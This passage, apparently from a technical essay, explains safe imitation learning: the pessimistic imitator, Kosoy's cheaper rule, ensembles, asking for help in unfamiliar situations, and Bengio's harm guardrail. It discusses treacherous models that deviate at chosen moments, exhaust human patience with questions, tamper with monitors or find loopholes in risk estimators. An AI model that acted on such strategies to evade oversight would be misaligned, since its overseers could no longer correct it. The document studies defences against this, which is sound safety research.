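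Kalai and colleagues give an example of what a stronger model falls back on when it lacks the answer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Both patterns are compatible with the ideal, since a capable imitator should mostly produce something human-like, such as a plausible date, and should show simple behaviour when its better models stop working. But they could also have ordinary causes. Human text contains lists, refrains and copied passages, so a network learns that repetition often continues once it has begun. These studies also examine what models usually write, while the switching-model argument concerns actions that may have a probability of 2 in a billion. A model could hallucinate fluently in every test and still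 give "send every document" a much higher or lower probability than that.

### Why a nonzero probability proves little

Almost any language model gives sending the contract some probability because of *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, which is always positive. This has nothing to do with Bayes' rule, since a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, also gives every token a positive probability. The only exception is rounding, because a computer that uses 32-bit numbers stores the probability as zero once a score is about 100 below the highest one.

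Kalai and Vempala make the same point about hallucinations. A model that gives every string a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability, so the interesting question is how often it hallucinates.

The size of a single probability isn't enough to separate the two explanations either. If refusing and sending each took one token, and the score for sending were 20.1 below the score for refusing, softmax would give sending a probability of about 2 in a billion, the same as a 29-bit switch. An experimenter has to look at how the probability changes with the behaviour. Suppose one imitator is a mixture with a 29-bit switch to sending everything, while another gives each document sent a fixed probability of 2 in a billion because of softmax alone. For three behaviours, the table gives −ln of the probability of the whole series, in nats. It assumes that a switch to random replies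 also takes 29 bits.

| Behaviour after the lawyer writes | Mixture | Fixed softmax floor |
|---|---|---|
| Send one document | about 20 | about 20 |
| Send 100 documents in a row | about 20 | about 2,010 |
| Send 50 and refuse 50, in no pattern | about 90 | about 1,005 |

The first row doesn't distinguish the two imitators. In the other rows, they differ even in how they order the probabilities. The mixture assigns a higher probability to the regular series of 100 documents than to the irregular series of 50, while the fixed floor assigns it a lower one.

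Real networks complicate this test because they copy from their context. In the Mixtral experiment, empty replies became likely after the first few, as they would under a mixture, but a learned tendency to continue repetitions would have the same effect. The first strange action is therefore more informative than the hundredth, provided the experimenter knows what an ideal imitator would have predicted.

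An experimenter could compare a trained network with the Bayesian ideal by using artificial demonstrators. These would be a few thousand short programs, some of which change their behaviour when a certain symbol appears. The experimenter would train the network on records of what the programs do, holding back some of the symbols and some of the new behaviours. The experimenter would then introduce a held-back symbol and compare the network's probabilities with those of the exact Bayesian mixture over the same set of programs.

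Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a new behaviour that takes ten more bits to describe should be about a thousand times less probable. A bare softmax floor would not produce this relationship, and a network that reverts to the average would favour whatever was most common in its training data. The experimenter should also repeat the test with more training records that don't contain the held-back symbol. If the network behaves like the mixture, its probability for a switch should stay roughly the same. If it behaves like Rudner and colleagues' robots, the probability should shrink as training continues, even though the network has learned nothing about the new situation.

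## Can an imitator avoid keeping this weight?

An imitator can keep the switching models without letting them add probability to its actions. The *pessimistic imitator*, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022, gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns, and asks the demonstrator what to do with a probability equal to whatever is left over. If the method's assumptions hold, a reward-seeking learner can't exploit this imitator the way it can exploit a Bayesian mixture. But the demonstrator has to stay available, perhaps for a very large number of questions, so we should first check whether a less demanding method would work.

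### Cutting off unlikely outputs

The simplest remedy is to keep the Bayesian mixture but set every output probability below a threshold, say 1%, to zero and rescale the rest. The mixture can still update its weights using the full probabilities, which avoids the undefined updates that a prior of zero can cause. A learner with a KL penalty could then never choose an output below the threshold, because the penalty would be infinite.

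The threshold would stop an assistant from sending the contract if that were a single step with a probability of 2 in a billion. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the threshold applies to each token separately. Five tokens with a probability of 1.8% each also have a joint probability of about 2 in a billion, and all five pass the threshold. The learner incurs the same 20 nats either way, so it only has to find a wording that spreads them over several tokens. A threshold of 0.05% would also have changed nothing in the earlier table of requests from lawyers, because the imitator never gave less than 0.1% to sending the next document.

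With a threshold of 10%, the learner would need at least nine tokens instead of five. But this would also remove much ordinary text, since names, figures and unusual words often have a low probability at any given point. A threshold for whole replies fails because an ordinary reply can be far less probable than sending the contract. If each word of an ordinary 100-word refusal has a probability of 5%, the whole refusal has a probability of about 10^−130.

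### Dropping the longest programs

A designer could instead narrow the prior by dropping only the models whose prior weight falls below some limit, since giving zero weight to every switching model has the drawbacks described earlier. Suppose the representative's true policy has a program of 1,000 bits and its switching version has one of 1,029 bits. Under the universal prior, a limit of 2^−1010 keeps the true policy and drops the switching version.

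The designer could set this limit only by knowing, to within 29 bits, the length of a program that nobody has written. A limit of 2^−1100 is low enough to keep both the true policy and the switching version, at the usual odds, while a limit of 2^−900 drops both.

### How the pessimistic imitator works

The pessimistic imitator chooses each action in four steps:

1. It ranks the candidate models by posterior weight. Only the demonstrator's own actions count as evidence, so the imitator avoids the self-delusion of learning from its own choices.
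2. It forms a *top set* of models. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator. Her answer becomes the action, and also counts as new evidence.

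The top set is finite even if there are infinitely many candidate models. The model in nth place can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n models, so the set has at most 1/α members.

Suppose there are only two candidates, Lenient with weight 0.999 and Pliable with weight 0.001, and α is 0.0001. Both belong to the top set.

| Situation and response | Lenient | Pliable | Pessimistic imitator |
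|---|---|---|---|
| Discount request: grant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Discount request: refuse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discount request: ask her | | | 0 |
| Lawyer's demand: send the contract | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer's demand: refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawyer's demand: ask her | | | 1 |

The imitator handles discounts without asking the representative, because the two models agree about them. When the lawyer writes, the imitator is certain to ask. If the representative refuses, Pliable's weight falls to zero, and the imitator will refuse the next lawyer without asking. A Bayesian mixture of the same two models would have had a 0.1% chance of sending the contract and would never have asked.

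Models can also disagree partially. Suppose Strict, which grants one discount in four, starts with half the weight. The lowest probabilities for a discount request are 1/4 for granting and 1/4 for refusing, so the imitator asks half the time. After about 18 answers, of which three quarters are grants, Strict's weight is too low for it to stay in the top set, and the imitator stops asking about discounts. This takes about 36 requests, because the imitator asks about only half of them.

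In a mixture, Pliable's weight adds to the probability of sending the contract. In the pessimistic imitator, adding a model to the top set can only lower the probabilities of acting and so raise the probability of asking. If even one model in the top set gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take that action on its own.

But the choice of α matters. If α were 0.01, Pliable would fall outside the top set, and the imitator would refuse the lawyer without asking. This would be correct for most representatives, but if this one would comply, the imitator would never learn that.

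### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the representative's true policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays in the top set at every step with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

The reason is that the weight of the true policy rarely falls far below its starting value. Let p be its current weight, and let μ and ξ be the true policy and the mixture. If the representative takes action a, Bayes' rule changes the weight to p × μ(a)/ξ(a). The average of the inverse of this new weight, over the actions she might take, is

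Σ_a μ(a) × ξ(a) / (p × μ(a)) = Σ_a ξ(a) / p ≤ 1/p

The inverse of the weight therefore never rises on average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this inverse to a share price. If nobody can expect to make money by holding a share, the chance that its price ever reaches 100 times today's level is at most 1%. Likewise, the chance that the true policy's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the true policy has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the top set.

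While the true policy is in the set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action can't exceed the representative's own probability of taking it. The action can also happen when the imitator asks her and she chooses it herself. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ) times hers, which is at most double. For example, if she would send the contract with a probability of one in a million, theobability that either she or the imitator sends it is at most two in a million, and if she would never send it, that probability is zero.

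A second theorem limits the questions:

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

Here θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions. The proof bounds the squared disagreement between the leading models on the demonstrator's answers. Because these answers arrive only with probability θ_t, a third factor of θ_t appears. The finite sum means questions become rare, but they may never stop. If θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of θ_t³ would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

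The guarantee for long sequences of events is much weaker than the one for single actions, because the factors of up to 1 + θ multiply from step to step. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true policy starts with half the weight and α is 0.01. Over 1,000 emails, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's formula gives an upper limit below 100% only for events that the representative would cause with probability below about 10^−21,000. They say much better bounds may be possible.

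### A safer reference for the learner

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for a reinforcement learner. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human does. Therefore

KL(learner ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(learner ‖ human)

Any limit on the first divergence is at least as strict as the same limit on the second. Ordinary imitation training does not provide this control. In the first example of KL divergence, the control would raise the penalty for always sending the contract from 4.6 nats to at least 13.8, the figure for the representative herself.

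A limit of 30 nats may still let the learner send the contract if the demonstrator would send it one time in a million. The designer has to either trust the demonstrator never to send it or choose a limit low enough to rule it out.

The limit can also exclude every action. When Lenient and Pliable disagree about the lawyer, the imitator gives both sending and refusing zero probability, so both have an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the learner decline to act, and suggest that it then ask a human. If an interrupted history has zero utility, the learner has a reason to act whenever the limit allows. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could restrict what a highly capable system achieves.

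An implementation would need the 2022 paper's rule, in which the weights depend only on the demonstrator's actions. In the 2024 paper's notation, they depend on the whole history, including the learner's actions. In the earlier example, Careful sends a document by mistake once in a thousand requests, and a switching model with a weight of 2^−29 always sends one. Suppose α is 10^−12. If the learner's actions count as evidence, Careful drops out of the top set after the learner has sent seven documents, which add about 48 nats in total, and later documents add nothing. If only the representative's actions count, every document adds at least 6.9 nats, however many the learner sends.

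### Half a million models of a travel agent

The simulated travel agency shows the pessimistic imitator in operation. On average, the first client asks for a restaurant on a quarter of the steps, and each of the other two asks on a sixteenth. On the remaining steps no client writes, and every model predicts that the demonstrator does nothing. A client leaves if some wrong set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right one.

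Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10^−14 and ran the simulation with 20 random seeds. In 32,768 steps the imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 times, and no client left. Clients write on only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on roughly 4% of their requests.

In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading model gave a certain combination of restaurant features for the second client a probability of 2/9. Another model in the top set gave it 1/9, so the cautious imitator chose that combination on its own with a probability of only 1/9.

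The test favoured the imitator, because the true demonstrator was one of the candidates and the simulation contained nothing like the lawyer's demand. It shows that the imitator can become nearly self-sufficient when its candidates differ in everyday behaviour, because each answer then rules out many of them.

### The price of the guarantees

The theorem on questions would not have helped predict that result. If all 531,441 candidates start with equal weight, the formula limits the sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, but the sum can't exceed the expected number of questions, which was under 500.

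The limit also grows quickly as the model class grows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, the true policy's prior weight. The factor α^−3 then grows like 1/w³, and multiplying by the factor 1/w makes the limit grow like 1/w⁴. Halving w therefore multiplies the limit by 16. Under the universal prior, the limit for a policy with a thousand-bit program is above 2^4000.

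They suggest first training on a long series of the demonstrator's actions and using the resulting posterior as a new prior. If half of the models confidently predict one action and the other half confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the true policy's weight. Ten years of emails could increase that weight enormously, and the designer could then choose a much larger α.

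But the emails raise the weights of Lenient and its switching versions together. Suppose Lenient has half the weight after training and the designer sets α to 0.00001. The top set still includes a version with a ten-bit switch, so its event will prompt a question, but it excludes one with a 29-bit switch, whose event will not. This saves many questions if the representative is Lenient. If she is one of the excluded versions, the guarantee doesn't apply to her, and the designer can't tell from the emails which she is. Choosing α therefore means deciding in advance which surprises are too improbable to ask about. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating w.

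Realizability, the condition that some candidate matches the representative exactly, is harder to meet. If it fails, every model in the top set might agree on an action she would never take, and the imitator would take it without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator stays safe if the closest candidate rarely causes bad events, but they don't prove this.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that finding a practical approximation of the pessimistic imitator was an open problem, so they could not test the idea on a language model.

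### How many questions would it have to ask?

In the comments on Cohen's 2021 forum post about the pessimistic imitator, Paul Christiano raised the problem of how many questions the imitator has to ask. Suppose there are 100 models of a person whose actions are completely predictable. One model is right, and the other 99 are bad. The imitator has to make 100 decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one of them, which nobody can identify in advance, all 99 bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other 99 decisions, a different bad model predicts a wrong action, and the other 98 bad models predict the right one.

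On every decision, 99 models make the same prediction and one makes a different one. The 99 are usually right, but on one decision the other model is. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask all 100 times. With N equally weighted models it has to ask N times, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. The total error of an ordinary Bayesian mixture grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano expected the prior weight of a correct model of a human to be so small that asking 1/w questions would be infeasible.

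Cohen agreed that the number of questions could grow at least this fast, and said that his own bound was worse. But he called the example "pretty preposterous" as a description of real data. If the imitator's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one will probably have predicted something else. While this continues, each answer removes a large share of the weight, and the number of questions grows only logarithmically.

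Eventually, the remaining models might all predict well and deviate only at chosen moments. The number of questions would then depend on the ratio of the weight of these treacherous models to the weight of the correct one. Cohen thought even this estimate might be too pessimistic, because some moments are much better for a deviation than others, so many treacherous models would deviate at the same ones. The imitator may need a thousand questions to eliminate a thousand equally weighted models that each deviate at a different event, but it needs only one if they all deviate when the lawyer writes.

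Christiano doubted that competent treacherous models would deviate at the same moments. A model gains nothing by deviating when the imitator is almost certain to ask a question, so it should choose a less obvious moment. He argued that with a billion such models and a limit of a billion questions, the designer would lose at least as much as from a deviation at the billionth-best opportunity.

In the same discussion, Cohen answered that the imitator asks the human a question whenever its top models disagree, so a deviation at any moment leads to a question, provided that an honest model is in the top set. The models could still defeat the imitator by triggering questions until the human lost patience. But the models that deviated first would lose their weight and only later ones would benefit, so Cohen saw no reason to expect any model to deviate first.

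Another participant suggested that the treacherous models might all imitate the true one until it had dropped out of the top set, and then deviate together. Cohen replied that this can't happen if α is low enough, because imitating the true model doesn't reduce its weight. This answers the suggestion well, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions the imitator may need to ask. If the treacherous models have 2^100 times the weight of the honest one, as Christiano thought possible, asking a number of questions proportional to that ratio is unworkable.

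### Kosoy's cheaper rule

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks less often by assuming more. It covers a person with two possible actions, 0 and 1, and models that each predict one action with certainty. The designer assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign models together have a prior weight of at most ε. The imitator discards every model with a weight below δ. At each step it then compares the total prior weights, p₀ and p₁, of the surviving models that predict each action:

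- If p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or no surviving model predicts 1, it chooses 0.
- If p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or no surviving model predicts 0, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise it asks.

A lead of more than ε can't be due to malign models, because their combined weight is at most ε. The imitator would therefore have chosen the same action without them.

The rule calls for a question only when the two sides are nearly balanced. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, each answer removes about half of it, so this stage takes roughly log₂(1/ε) questions. Roughly ε/δ models then remain, since each weighs at least δ, and every further answer removes at least one. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the two stages take on the order of 10 and 100 questions. A number proportional to 1/δ would be on the order of 100,000.

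In the example where Lenient has weight 0.999 and Pliable has 0.001, Kosoy's rule refuses the lawyer without asking, while the pessimistic imitator asks. The rule can avoid asking only because it assumes that malign models have little weight. In Christiano's example, the bad models have 99% of the weight, so ε/δ is 99 and the rule does little or nothing to reduce the number of questions.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and perfectly predictable humans. For people whose behaviour is partly random, he expected the number to grow like (ε/δ)², because a treacherous model could shift the probabilities many times by a small amount. Cohen was less sure that the argument would carry over, because infinitely many small probabilities can add up to infinity.

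Kosoy's sketch also assumes that any predictor built only from non-malign models is safe. Kosoy noted a problem with a related assumption, since a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless model. Christiano added the practical concerns that running all the relevant models instead of one could multiply the computation required by ε/δ, and that if many AI systems relied on such a rule, they might all stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting was itself dangerous.

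### Ensembles of networks

Developers could approximate the top set with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The assistant would give each action the lowest probability that any of the networks gives it, and ask for help when the networks disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 system whose designers found that the imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator if the ensemble disagreed. That experiment, like the others they cite, used an environment that restarts.

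The ensemble has to contain a network that disagrees at the right moment. Suppose each trained network has a 20% chance of being one that would refuse the lawyer. If a developer trains five networks independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the other third of cases, all five would send the contract and nobody asks the representative. Networks with the same design and data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance of a useful disagreement may be lower. Combining networks also failed to fix the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found in simulated robots.

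Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse the method without a strong argument that an ensemble's networks cover all the relevant explanations of the data.

Kosoy proposed searching for the missing disagreement directly. For each prediction, the developer would train a second model to make the opposite prediction and compare how quickly the two models learned, or how large their parameters had to be. If a model that refuses the lawyer fits the emails as easily as one that complies, the assistant should ask. This method fits the switching-model argument better than a random collection of networks does, but it requires extra training for every prediction that matters.

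### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An imitator can also decide when to ask for help by using the distance between situations instead of comparing models. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) starts with no data and can ask a mentor at any step. It works out what it would do, then asks unless the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation.

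The argument begins with a problem that no agent can solve alone. One action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. An agent that has to try both will eventually make the irreversible mistake, but a mentor can point out the right action before the agent tries either.

The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that if the mentor's action is right in one situation, using it in another lowers the reward by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. With this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. They believe this is the first such result for an agent in an unlimited range of situations where mistakes can be permanent.

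But the share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table ignores constant factors and assumes a million steps.

| Numbers describing each situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. The agent has to ask so many questions because it must cover the whole space of situations and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data would help considerably.

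The sales assistant would have difficulty measuring the distance. A discount request and a lawyer's demand are both polite emails that ask for something, so a crude measure might place them close together, and the assistant would then reply to the lawyer without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, so their approach still requires realizability.

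### Bounding the harm instead of the action

Bengio and colleagues construct the top set in the same way, but from models of the world instead of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A *guardrail*, a check that runs before every action, blocks the action if the highest such probability in the top set exceeds a threshold. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest probability is never below the true probability of harm.

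This approach can benefit from keeping rival models. Suppose one model predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether a monitoring system records harm. While the monitor works, both make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both stay in the top set. If the first model counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt to tamper.

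Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 models of their rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game, so high rewards and safety conflicted. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, which left few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

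The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely models, 90% confidence requires an α below about 0.0001. At least in this small test, the guarantee therefore did not cover the settings that performed usefully.

Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, along with estimating the weights efficiently and finding the most cautious plausible model in time. They expect to make these estimates with neural networks, which make errors. An agent that proposes actions might then learn to find "loopholes in the risk estimator", much as a reward-seeking learner finds the actions that an imitator has failed to rule out.
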